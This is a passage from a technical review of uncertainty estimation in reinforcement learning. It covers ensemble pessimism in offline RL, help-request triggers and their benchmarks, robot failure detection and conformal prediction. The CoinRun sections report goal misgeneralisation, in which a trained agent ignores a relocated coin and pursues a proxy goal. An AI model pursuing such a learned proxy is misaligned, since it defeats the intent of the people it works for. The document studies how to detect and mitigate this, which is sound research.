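Value-based methods skip the simulator and apply the penalty to the values themselves. In an actor-critic algorithm, one network (the actor) chooses actions and Q-networks (the critics) score them. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, start from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that normally has two critics, and raise the number to N. In their version, SAC-N, every critic learns from the same target. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target is

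r + γ × min over j of Q_j(s′, a′)

where a′ is the actor's choice in the next state. The actor also maximises the minimum. In the earlier example of five networks, both actions had an average value of 10, but the lowest estimate was 4 for the unfamiliar action and 9.8 for the familiar one, so the actor prefers the familiar action.

The penalty grows with the number of critics. If the critics' values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is about m − kσ, where k depends on the number of critics. By An and colleagues' formula, k is 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. The minimum is therefore an approximate lower confidence bound, but going from ten critics to 500 less than doubles the penalty.

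On recordings of Hopper, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates rise or fall together as the action changes. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and both estimates rise by 2 per unit as the action moves right. Half a unit to the right, both predict 11, so there is no disagreement to penalise. If one estimate rises at that rate and the other falls at the same rate, they predict 11 and 9, and the minimum is 9.

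Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the critics' loss that makes these slopes differ more at recorded actions. This cut the number of critics for Hopper to 50. Training the critics only to vary more in their estimates worked less well. On recordings of an expert Walker, the estimates then had standard deviations of 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy was almost worthless. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the robot walked well.

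The amount of disagreement in EDAC depends partly on a weight, η, that the designer chooses. This makes the disagreement harder to interpret as a measure of what the records leave unknown.

### How a shared target can turn caution into optimism

SAC-N and EDAC, like many other ensemble methods, use one pessimistic target for all their critics. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that sharing a target this way can raise value estimates instead of lowering them.

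Lowering a critic's target in one place may raise its predicted value in another. Suppose a critic fits a line to the values y₀ at point 0 and y₁ at point 1, then uses it to predict the value at point 2. The prediction is 2y₁ − y₀. Because y₀ has a negative weight, the prediction goes up by 1 if pessimism lowers the target y₀ by 1. Neural networks can also extrapolate with negative weights, so pessimism may have the same effect on them.

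Ghasemipour and colleagues worked this out for infinitely wide networks evaluating a fixed policy, with the mean minus one standard deviation as the pessimistic estimate. Let D be the part of a critic's values that comes from its random starting weights and remains after it fits the data. Let B be the matrix that carries values back over many steps:

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

C describes how strongly the prediction at each next state and action depends on each recorded one. After many updates, the amount subtracted from the mean value is

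separate targets: √( average over critics of (B × D)² )

shared targets: B × √( average over critics of D² )

With separate targets, the algorithm carries each critic's values back separately and then measures their spread as a square root, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, it measures the spread first and then carries it back through B, which can contain negative numbers, so the result can be negative.

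Suppose the row of B for some action contains 1 and −0.8, and the standard deviations of D at the two recorded points are 1 and 2. The shared-target penalty is 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so subtracting it adds 0.6 to the value. With separate targets, the penalty is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9, if the two parts of D vary independently.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily such cases arise by running 1,000 small simulations with linear critics, for which the same formulas hold. Each simulation had 25 recorded steps, with random rewards and with states and actions of 30 random numbers each. They discarded runs whose values might grow without limit. In 221 of the 1,000 runs, at least one next state and action received a bonus instead of a penalty. The problem can therefore occur without elaborate construction, but the 22% rate is not an estimate of how often real applications go wrong, since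 the data were pure noise and a single bad pair was enough for a run to count.

### Training the critics separately

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) gives each critic its own target, r + γQ_i(s′, a′). It applies pessimism only through the actor, which maximises the mean of the critics' estimates minus 4 or 8 times their standard deviation. The code differs from the shared-target versions by two lines.

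The clearest test was antmaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. It gets a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 everywhere else. The recordings show the robot running along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to piece together parts of different recordings. These are scores out of 100, with the scores of the two older methods taken from their original papers:

| Maze and recordings | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
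|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched to shared targets, the agents failed these tasks completely. This happened with both 4 and 64 critics, and whether the target used the minimum or the mean minus a standard deviation. Since little else changed, this is strong evidence that sharing the target can ruin an ensemble.

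Results on simulated running and hopping were more mixed. With four critics, the shared minimum did about as well as MSG. With 64, it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance stayed steady. Yet An and colleagues used a shared minimum over as many as 500 critics and got excellent results on the same kinds of tasks. So the flaw does not always matter, and nobody can tell from the formula alone when it will.

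MSG can also combine disagreement with a term like the one in conservative Q-learning, and the 64-critic version did so in three of the four mazes in the table. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term can be necessary when the data come only from experts. Without examples of bad actions, the ensemble has little basis for predicting what other actions are worth.

### Cheaper ensembles

Training 64 separate critics took about nine times as long as training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that work well in ordinary prediction tasks. The multi-head design shares every layer of the network except the last. The multi-input multi-output design, or MIMO, runs all the members through one network with separate inputs and outputs. Batch ensembles share one set of weights and give each member a small adjustment to every layer.

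With 64 members, the multi-head design ran at 88% of the speed of a single network. The low-compute ensembles were competitive on the simpler running tasks, where batch ensembles did best, but all three failed for most settings in the mazes. A plausible reason is that critics with shared weights also share errors, so their estimates agree where those of separate networks would not.

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) return to this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, posted as a preprint in February 2026. The critics share a weight matrix in each layer, and each critic modifies it with two vectors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights, while ten that share a matrix in this way need about 70,700. Nguyen and colleagues report state-of-the-art benchmark scores with close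 to the computing resources of one network. But both of Ghasemipour and colleagues' concerns apply, because the design closely resembles batch ensembles and the target is the minimum over the critics.

### Replacing the minimum with an uncertainty set

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, question SAC-N's use of the minimum across critics. Suppose one critic values actions A and B at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, so a policy that picks A or B with equal probability appears to be worth 4, even though both critics would value it at 7. Xie and colleagues had the same problem in their example of two states with uncertain values, and they solved it by applying pessimism to the whole policy.

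Chenreddy and Delage do something similar within each state. They construct a set of plausible lists of action values and score the policy by the worst list in the set. In SAC-N, this set is a box that allows every combination of values between the critics' extremes. A tighter set contains only mixtures of the critics' own lists, which gives a score of 7 in the example. Another is an ellipsoid shaped by how the critics' values vary together.

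An Epinet can also replace the ensemble. It is a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input, and each vector produces a different list of values, as if from a different critic. A fixed, untrained component keeps the lists varied where data are scarce. In one version, a formula gives the ellipsoid without any sampling.

The gains were largest with little data. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 recorded steps, while the ellipsoid methods scored 97. With 100,000 steps, SAC-N scored 98 and the ellipsoid methods scored 104 to 107. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the gap at 1,000 steps was only 1 to 3 points. On five Atari games, the Epinet version was always among the top three methods.

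These sets make pessimism less excessive, but the resulting estimate is still not a proven bound. An ellipsoid that covers 90% of the sampled critics need not have a 90% chance of containing the true values. The sampled critics also still learn from the same pessimistic target, and Chenreddy and Delage note that without further restraints, training could make them identical, which would shrink the set to a single point even where the data are poor. They leave guarantees for finite data to future work.

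### High scores from tuned penalties

D4RL is the standard set of recorded datasets for comparing offline methods. It includes the antmaze tasks and the simulated running and hopping tasks. Scores range from 0 (random) to 100 (expert), as before. An and colleagues tested several methods on 18 of the running and hopping datasets. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

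| Dataset | Imitation | MOReL | Conservative Q-learning | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 43.2 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Cheetah, expert | 91.8 | 8.4 | 97.3 | 105.2 | 106.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 84.0 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker, medium | 70.9 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Average of all 18 | 49.9 | 65.1 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

This comparison leaves out MOPO, but an earlier one by Kidambi and colleagues includes it. Across 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 36.6, conservative Q-learning 54.9 and MOReL 64.4. The scores for the methods other than MOReL were taken from published papers.

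Such rankings are fragile. On one Hopper dataset, the original paper on conservative Q-learning reported a score of 48.6 for the method, while An and colleagues got 86.3 when they ran it on a corrected version of the data with different settings. Still, SAC-N and EDAC lead by a large and consistent enough margin to suggest that ensemble penalties are useful for running and hopping tasks.

Researchers chose the size of the penalties to get good scores, so the penalties are not necessarily valid error bounds. Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of λ and simulation length on each dataset and reported the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues tuned β with trial runs in the real environment. An and colleagues used from 10 to 500 critics for SAC-N, depending on the dataset. With 50 critics on the medium Hopper data, raising η from 0 to 0.5 increased EDAC's score from 7 to 102,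 although most Hopper datasets gave high scores over a fairly wide range of η.

An offline agent could not tune itself this way, because testing each setting requires running a policy in the real environment. The setting with the best return also may not produce penalties large enough to cover the errors. In the example of two actions with 400 and 4 trials, the agent still chose action A when its penalties were four times too small. If A is the better action, that agent scores as well as one with valid penalties.

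When Yu and colleagues used the model's actual prediction error as the penalty, the robot jumped slightly worse than when they used their rough estimate of it. In Chenreddy and Delage's simplest tests, an ellipsoid covering 90% of the critics scored as well as or better than one covering all of them, probably because it left out a few extreme critics.

MSG's best settings are just as hard to interpret. If the critics' standard deviation accurately measured normally distributed errors, a margin of 2 standard deviations would fail about 2% of the time and a margin of 4 about once in 30,000. Ghasemipour and colleagues needed 4 or 8. Perhaps the standard deviation is much smaller than the typical error, or perhaps extra caution helps in mazes. Only a direct comparison of the penalties with the actual errors could distinguish these explanations.

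## Can an agent's own uncertainty tell it when to ask for help?

The evidence so far suggests that an agent's uncertainty is only sometimes a good guide to when it should ask for help. An agent that asks a mentor for help when it is uncertain does better than one that never asks, but so does an agent that asks at random. In the most detailed experiment on a reinforcement learning agent, asking at random beat every rule for when to ask that was based on the agent's action probabilities, and roughly tied with the best of the other rules. Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 have found rules that are clearly better than chance, though researchers used examples of failure to train or tune them.

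### How the triggers work

A trigger computes a score at every step and hands control to the mentor when the score crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

An agent can ask for help when the members of an ensemble disagree. RCMP, a 2020 method, asks when several value estimates for the same state differ too much. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) describes RCMP as the closest method to its own. EnsembleDAgger, from 2018, trains several networks to imitate the mentor and gives the mentor control when their proposed actions differ too much. If five networks propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the agent steers, but if they propose −10, 0, 2, 5 and 13, the mentor steers. During training, the method also checks that the agent's action is close to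 the mentor's, so the mentor has to choose an action at every step. After training, it uses only the disagreement test.

ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, also estimates risk, because the networks can agree completely on a task where small errors cause failure. For example, a robot may have seen hundreds of needles threaded and still miss half the time. The method therefore learns how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state, and calls the mentor if either the disagreement or the risk of failure is too high. The robot takes over again once the risk has fallen and its proposed actions are close to the mentor's.

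Singi and colleagues use the variance of the return. Their method, HULA, trains a function M(s, a) alongside Q(s, a). Q estimates the average return and M estimates the average squared return, so the variance is M − Q². M has its own version of the Bellman update:

M(s, a) ← r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)

This comes from squaring the sum of r and γ times the later return. The paper prints the middle term without its r. If the return is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 25. If the return is always 5, Q is also 5, but M is 25 and the variance is zero.

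That variance is largely aleatoric, but asking still helped in these experiments because the mentor could remove the randomness. In two grid worlds, the agent slipped in a random direction on 55% of its moves, while the mentor never slipped. In another, the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself and could not tell similar places apart, while the mentor saw the whole map. HULA's estimates identified six to eight of the ten states with the highest true variance in each world. But the two networks are trained separately, without a constraint that keeps M above Q², so in an unfamiliar state the estimated variance could be far off or even negative.

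Many policies output a probability for every action, which provides an uncertainty score with little extra computation. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is low when one action has nearly all the probability. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal probabilities give 1.39. However, high entropy does not necessarily mean ignorance. A policy that passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, even if both routes are safe.

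An anomaly detector scores the observation instead of the agent's decision. Deep SVDD trains a network to map ordinary observations to points close to a fixed centre, then scores a new observation by how far from that centre the network maps it. The input can be the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it, taken from one of the last layers of the agent's network.

None of these scores measures whether the situation is dangerous or reversible, apart from ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues look for irreversibility directly. Their agent learns to detect and avoid states it could not leave without outside help, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off the table.

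Most of the scores also don't measure whether the mentor would do any better. Sequential learning to defer, a 2021 method for medical decisions, estimates the probability that handing over now would bring a better result than handing over later, after subtracting a penalty for asking. The estimate accounts for uncertainty about how the patient's condition will develop. If the mentor would add 2 points of value, asking is worthwhile when the penalty is 1 point but not when it is 3, however uncertain the agent is. Cohen and Hutter's query rule also compares the mentor's value with the agent's, but it uses a random margin instead of a penalty.

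An agent can learn this trade-off by trial and error if it practises with the mentor. Singi and colleagues trained such agents as a comparison for HULA, which needs no mentor during training. Each made about 70,000 requests while learning the grid worlds. HULA did about as well as these agents in one grid world. It did worse in another, where the best route was a shortcut that relied on help, because HULA never plans to ask and so took a longer route. In the world with limited vision, HULA did better when the budget was between three and eight requests.

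The thresholds come from different places:

| Trigger | Score | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Spread of proposed actions | The designer picks a number |
| ThriftyDAgger | Spread of proposed actions, and estimated risk | The designer picks a target rate of asking, and the method uses the matching quantiles of earlier scores |
| HULA | Variance of the return | The designer varies it until the requests fit a budget |
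| Entropy | Spread of the action probabilities | Usually a percentile of the scores in training |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre | Usually a percentile of the scores in training |
| Sequential learning to defer | Chance that asking now is better than asking later | The designer sets the cost of a request |

A percentile controls how often an agent asks in familiar situations, but it does not measure how large the agent's errors are. This is not a problem in itself, because a help trigger only has to rank the steps correctly.

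### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the ordinary version, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. In 2021, a team at AI Safety Camp moved the coin to random places. The trained agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

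Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could prevent this. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one agent on ordinary levels, and they trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, receiving a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. When it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. The researchers did not penalize requests, and they compared the triggers for asking at equal request rates.

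Five of the triggers used the action probabilities or the logits, which are the raw outputs the network converts into those probabilities. They were the entropy of the probabilities, the highest probability, the probability of the action the agent had sampled, the highest logit, and the logit of the sampled action. Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on ordinary levels and used percentiles of each score as thresholds. All five triggers did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

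But the agent asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. In a game, asking late only loses points, but a robot that asks after its mistake may ask too late for the help to be useful.

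The agent seems to have been about as certain on the new levels, where the coin had been moved, as on the levels it had trained on. With a threshold set at the 20th percentile on ordinary levels, it asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps on the new levels, and other percentiles matched just as closely. If the new levels had made the agent less certain overall, it would have asked more often.

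Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD. With raw images, it barely beat the triggers based on action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. With the agent's internal representation, it did clearly better. They also tried an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. This random asking significantly outperformed all five action-based triggers and did about as well as Deep SVDD. They found no link between Deep SVDD's requests and the appearance of the coin.

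### Why random asking did so well

The reason is probably timing. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and the agent passes the coin at step 40, reaches the wall at step 60 and stays there. An agent that asks for help on a random 20% of steps makes about eight requests before it passes the coin. An agent that makes nearly all its requests at the wall may make only one before it passes the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the early requests let the mentor guide the agent before it could go wrong.

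To find out how much better asking for help could work, they trained two triggers on the moved-coin levels. Each trigger learned by trial and error whether the agent or the mentor should choose the next action. A designer could not normally do this, because it requires access to the situations the agent is supposed to be unprepared for. Both triggers did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

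One of them took the raw image as input and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation as input and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many of the coins were on ledges, where the agent would otherwise have jumped over them.

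Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not seem to include the coin. PPO trains an agent to learn whatever helps it score, and on ordinary levels the agent could score without noticing the coin. A trigger that relies on such a representation cannot detect that the coin is in the wrong place.

This explanation is inferred from behaviour, but it is persuasive for the triggers that use the agent's internals. It can't be the whole explanation, because the raw images did show the coin and Deep SVDD did worse with them. The trigger that asked for help near ledges also shows that the internal representation contained enough information for excellent timing. The other methods had no way to identify ledges as important before encountering the new levels.

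A larger ensemble might not have helped either. If five agents all learn to run to the right, they will agree as they run past the coin. Cohen and Hutter's formal agent would keep both explanations of its past rewards, because "coins give reward" and "the right-hand end gives reward" fit the ordinary levels equally well. With enough pessimism, every plan could then have a worst case close to zero, and the agent would ask for help. A network trained on the same levels can end up with only one of these explanations and no sign that there was another.

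*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a short notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where some of this work took place, answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralisation. That is a fair answer about the benefit of having a competent mentor, but the random baseline suggests that the agent's uncertainty contributed little to the improvement.

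### Nineteen environments, and no best trigger

CoinRun might have been an unlucky choice, since the agent had learned to ignore the one object that mattered. Several of the same researchers therefore built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that decide when an agent should hand over control and when it should take it back. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* to compare 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five simulated robot tasks. In each environment, the agent had mastered one set of tasks and then faced a different set with a simulated mentor available.

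This time, each step under the mentor's control carried a penalty of α times the average reward per step that the mentor earns on its own. If the mentor earns 10 in a level of 50 steps, that average is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 for each step of help. Danesh and colleagues varied α and scored each method on its results over the whole range.

Danesh and colleagues also had to choose thresholds without using the mentor or the new tasks, so they simulated the problem on the training tasks. They trained a weaker version of the agent, used the real agent as its mentor, and tested thresholds at every tenth percentile. They then used the best-performing threshold for the real agent on the new tasks. This method requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do there, and they left out environments where they could not produce a suitably weak agent.

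No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the same way, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the action probabilities or logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 environments, so Deep SVDD's apparent advantage in CoinRun did not carry over to the other games.

Danesh and colleagues also investigated what limits these methods. Choosing the threshold with full access to the new tasks and the mentor hardly improved results in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the trigger with one trained on the new tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, even when the threshold is the best possible. Among the triggers trained on the new tasks, those given the raw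 observations did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's internal representation or its action probabilities. An agent trained only to do a task by itself apparently stores little that would help it decide when to ask for help.

The mentors were programs and the penalty per step was fixed, so the benchmark leaves out much of what makes it difficult to ask a person for help. Still, the benchmark makes it hard to dismiss the success of random asking as a quirk of one game.

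### Robot triggers that beat chance

The better results come from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied one of these models, π0-FAST. It generates movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, and produces a probability distribution for each token.

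For each token, the method computes the entropy, the improbability of the chosen token, and rough estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small second network reads these numbers for the whole sequence and predicts whether the robot needs help. To create the training labels, a person watched recordings of the robot and marked a step as needing help if the robot's action did not contribute to the task. The recordings showed a real robot arm doing tasks such as lifting a carrot in a toy kitchen, with 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with objects that were new or in different places.

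Karli and colleagues compared this learned trigger with an entropy threshold, set by conformal prediction to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The first column below is approximate because it is calculated from their reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Arrangement and trigger | Steps on which it asked | Needed help that it caught | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
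| Familiar, entropy threshold | 69% | 82% | 32% |
| Familiar, learned trigger | 27% | 78% | 80% |
| Changed, entropy threshold | 71% | 75% | 45% |
| Changed, learned trigger | 25% | 43% | 73% |

The same figures imply that the robot needed help on about 27% of steps in familiar arrangements and 43% in changed ones. If it had asked at random, the same percentages of its requests would have been needed. The entropy threshold was therefore hardly better than asking at random, particularly in changed arrangements. The learned trigger was clearly better than random. In changed arrangements, it caught 43% of the cases that needed help, while random requests on 25% of steps would have caught 25%.

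So the robot's uncertainty contained useful information in its pattern across the sequence, most of which was lost when it was reduced to a single number. This fits Danesh and colleagues' conclusion about simple thresholds. However, the learned trigger's success depended on people labeling the steps. When Karli and colleagues trained it only on whether each run had succeeded, it caught 19% of the steps that needed help in familiar arrangements and 10% in changed ones. The step labels are also partly subjective, since people can disagree about what counts as progress.

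Encouragingly, the trigger still worked when Karli and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to a differently trained copy of π0-FAST in a simulator with other tasks. They tested only how well it predicted whether a whole run would fail. The trigger trained on all the real recordings was right 82% of the time, compared with 94% for one trained on the simulated runs. In a separate test of timing, the learned trigger asked for help on 47% of steps in runs that failed and 5% in runs that succeeded. These experiments measured agreement with labels, not how many more tasks the robot would complete with a mentor's help.

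Many newer robot models don't output token probabilities, and training an ensemble of such large models takes a lot of compute. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead add small random changes to the weights of one trained model. They keep the original and four altered copies, and measure how much the five models' predictions of the next movements differ. They expect the changes to matter little in familiar situations, where the training data should have firmly fixed the model's behaviour.

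They tested this as a failure detector, with no mentor to ask. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Chance level is 0.5 for both. The simulated results cover 6,000 runs with changed positions, surroundings or objects. The real robot, which had trained with a green cup, had to pick up a black one in each of 50 runs.

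| Score | Simulation, AUROC | Simulation, balanced accuracy | Real robot, AUROC | Real robot, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement after changing the weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Entropy of sampled movement paths | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Novelty, by a network's prediction error | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
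| Novelty, by distance from known clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

Most of these scores are well above chance. In one failure that resembles CoinRun, the plate had moved, and the robot picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate used to be. The disagreement crossed its threshold before the robot failed. The method's AUROC was 0.961 on that group of tasks, but 0.640 on another group where objects had moved, and there three of the other four scores were worse than chance. As in YRC-Bench, the best score also changed from one setting to another. Novelty by prediction error had a mediocre average in simulation but was the best by a wide margin on the real robot.

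The method needs no failures to compute its score or set its threshold, but Lee and Har used failures to choose the size of the weight changes. On the real robot, they compared sizes on 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. A size of 0.10 gave an AUROC of 0.75. A size of 0.30 gave 0.40, which means that successful runs tended to get higher scores than failed ones. The best size in simulation had been 0.6. A designer without failures to test on could easily choose a size that makes the score useless.

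Another limitation is that a method can detect failures well but ask for help too late. Among the failures that the method detected, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through the run. That may leave time for a mentor to step in, but AUROC is calculated from one score for the whole run, so it doesn't measure how early the alarm came. Timing mattered in CoinRun, where random asking did well because many of its requests came early.

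### When an ensemble rarely disagrees

An ensemble's disagreement can also stay below its threshold almost all the time. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) found this in a simulated racing game where the agent steers a car from images. The paper used disagreement as a training reward rather than a reason to ask for help, but the calculation is the same. Five networks learned to imitate an expert driver, each from its own random resample of the demonstrations. The agent received +1 when their disagreement was below its 98th percentile on the demonstrations, and −1 when it was above.

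When the agent drew its actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps steering and throttle commands within the allowed range, the networks' disagreement often stayed below the threshold and the reward was almost always +1. A help trigger with the same threshold would hardly ever have fired. That could be correct if the car stayed in situations like those in the demonstrations, but the networks may also have agreed in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

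The study's disagreement score depends on the size of the agent's action as well as on how much the five networks disagree. The score is aᵀΣa, where a is the agent's action and Σ describes how the networks' proposals vary. Suppose the proposals for steering have a variance of 0.04 and the throttle is at zero. A full turn of the wheel (a steering value of 1) scores 0.04, a slight turn of 0.1 scores 0.0004, and an action of zero always scores zero. If the agent used this score to decide when to ask for help, it would miss any case where the networks disagree sharply but its own proposed action is close to zero.

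The reward still helped when demonstrations were scarce. With one demonstration, it improved on the best plain imitation by 61% or 112%, depending on which expert drove, although these figures come from checkpoints chosen by their true game score. With 20 demonstrations the advantage shrank, and in one of the two cases plain imitation did about 7% better.

### A small version of the formal agent

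The experiments above test uncertainty measures that designers added to agents trained in ordinary ways. Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke instead started from Cohen and Hutter's agent and tried to make it practical. They worked at the same 2021 camp as the team that moved the coin, with Michael Cohen as their research mentor, and published their code in the repository *Pessimistic Agents*.

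They replaced the formal agent's world-models with a distribution over the possible values of Q(s, a), which represents epistemic uncertainty. The agent acts on a low quantile of this distribution. With the 5% quantile, for example, a step toward the edge of a cliff that is worth 8 with 90% probability and 0 with 10% is valued at 0, and a step away that is certainly worth 5 is valued at 5. The agent therefore steps away, although the step toward the edge has the higher average value. They called the method distributional Q-learning, but that name usually refers to learning the spread of the returns themselves, which is closer to what HULA does.

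They tested it in a small grid world with random rewards and random slips, surrounded by cliffs. An agent that stepped over the edge received zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never over the edge, so it was safe but not very good. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a mentor could be a policy like this, which is known to be safe but which someone would like to improve.

According to the team's summary for the camp, the agent asked less as it learned and eventually stopped asking, earned more than its mentor, and never fell off a cliff. Cohen and Hutter proved these three properties for the formal agent. The result shows that a quantile of Q-values can reproduce them in at least one simple world, though the method has no proof of its own.

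The team planned to move on to balancing a pole without ever dropping it, using neural networks in place of the table. The repository lists the table version as done and the deep Q-learning version as work in progress. The deep version is harder because training a neural network on familiar actions can also make it confident about untried ones, whereas in a table the estimate for an untried action can stay uncertain.

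## Can conformal prediction give a trained agent a guarantee?

Conformal prediction can keep a trained agent's error rate below a chosen limit on average, as long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out cases used to set its threshold. It works with any network, however badly calibrated. The condition on new cases is hard to satisfy, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes the situations it encounters.

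### Ninety-nine cases and a threshold

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some cases that the model never saw in training. Every case gets a score, which is higher the worse the model did on it. Suppose a robot predicts where thrown objects will land, and the scores are its errors in centimetres on 99 throws. The designer will accept a larger error than the threshold on 10% of throws. The rule is to sort the scores and take number

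⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where n is the number of cases, α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 cm, there is at least a 90% chance that the hundredth object will land within 4 cm of the predicted spot.

The proof assumes that the hundredth throw is of the same kind as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 and staying within the threshold.

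This argument only needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof doesn't depend on the network, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, although the predictions would be too vague to use.

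The same method can rescale an ensemble's disagreement. The score is then the actual error divided by the ensemble's uncertainty estimate, and the threshold becomes a multiplier for that estimate. This corrects the scale of the uncertainty estimates but not their ranking. In the earlier example, errors of 0.1, 1 and 5 came with uncertainties of 5, 1 and 0.1. Covering all three errors requires a multiplier of 50, which puts a margin of 250 around the estimate that was off by 0.1.

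The guarantee holds only on average over cases, so coverage can still be poor in unfamiliar situations. A designer who can identify groups of cases in advance can calibrate each group separately, but no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it usually falls between 88% and 92%.

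Conformal prediction needs many cases to guarantee a very low error rate. With 99 cases and a target below 1%, the threshold would have to be the hundredth smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) sets the threshold to infinity when there are too few cases. A limit of one error in a million takes at least 999,999 cases. Conformal prediction is therefore a poor tool against unprecedented catastrophes, whereas Cohen and Hutter's formal agent needs no examples of them.

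### Asking when more than one option is left

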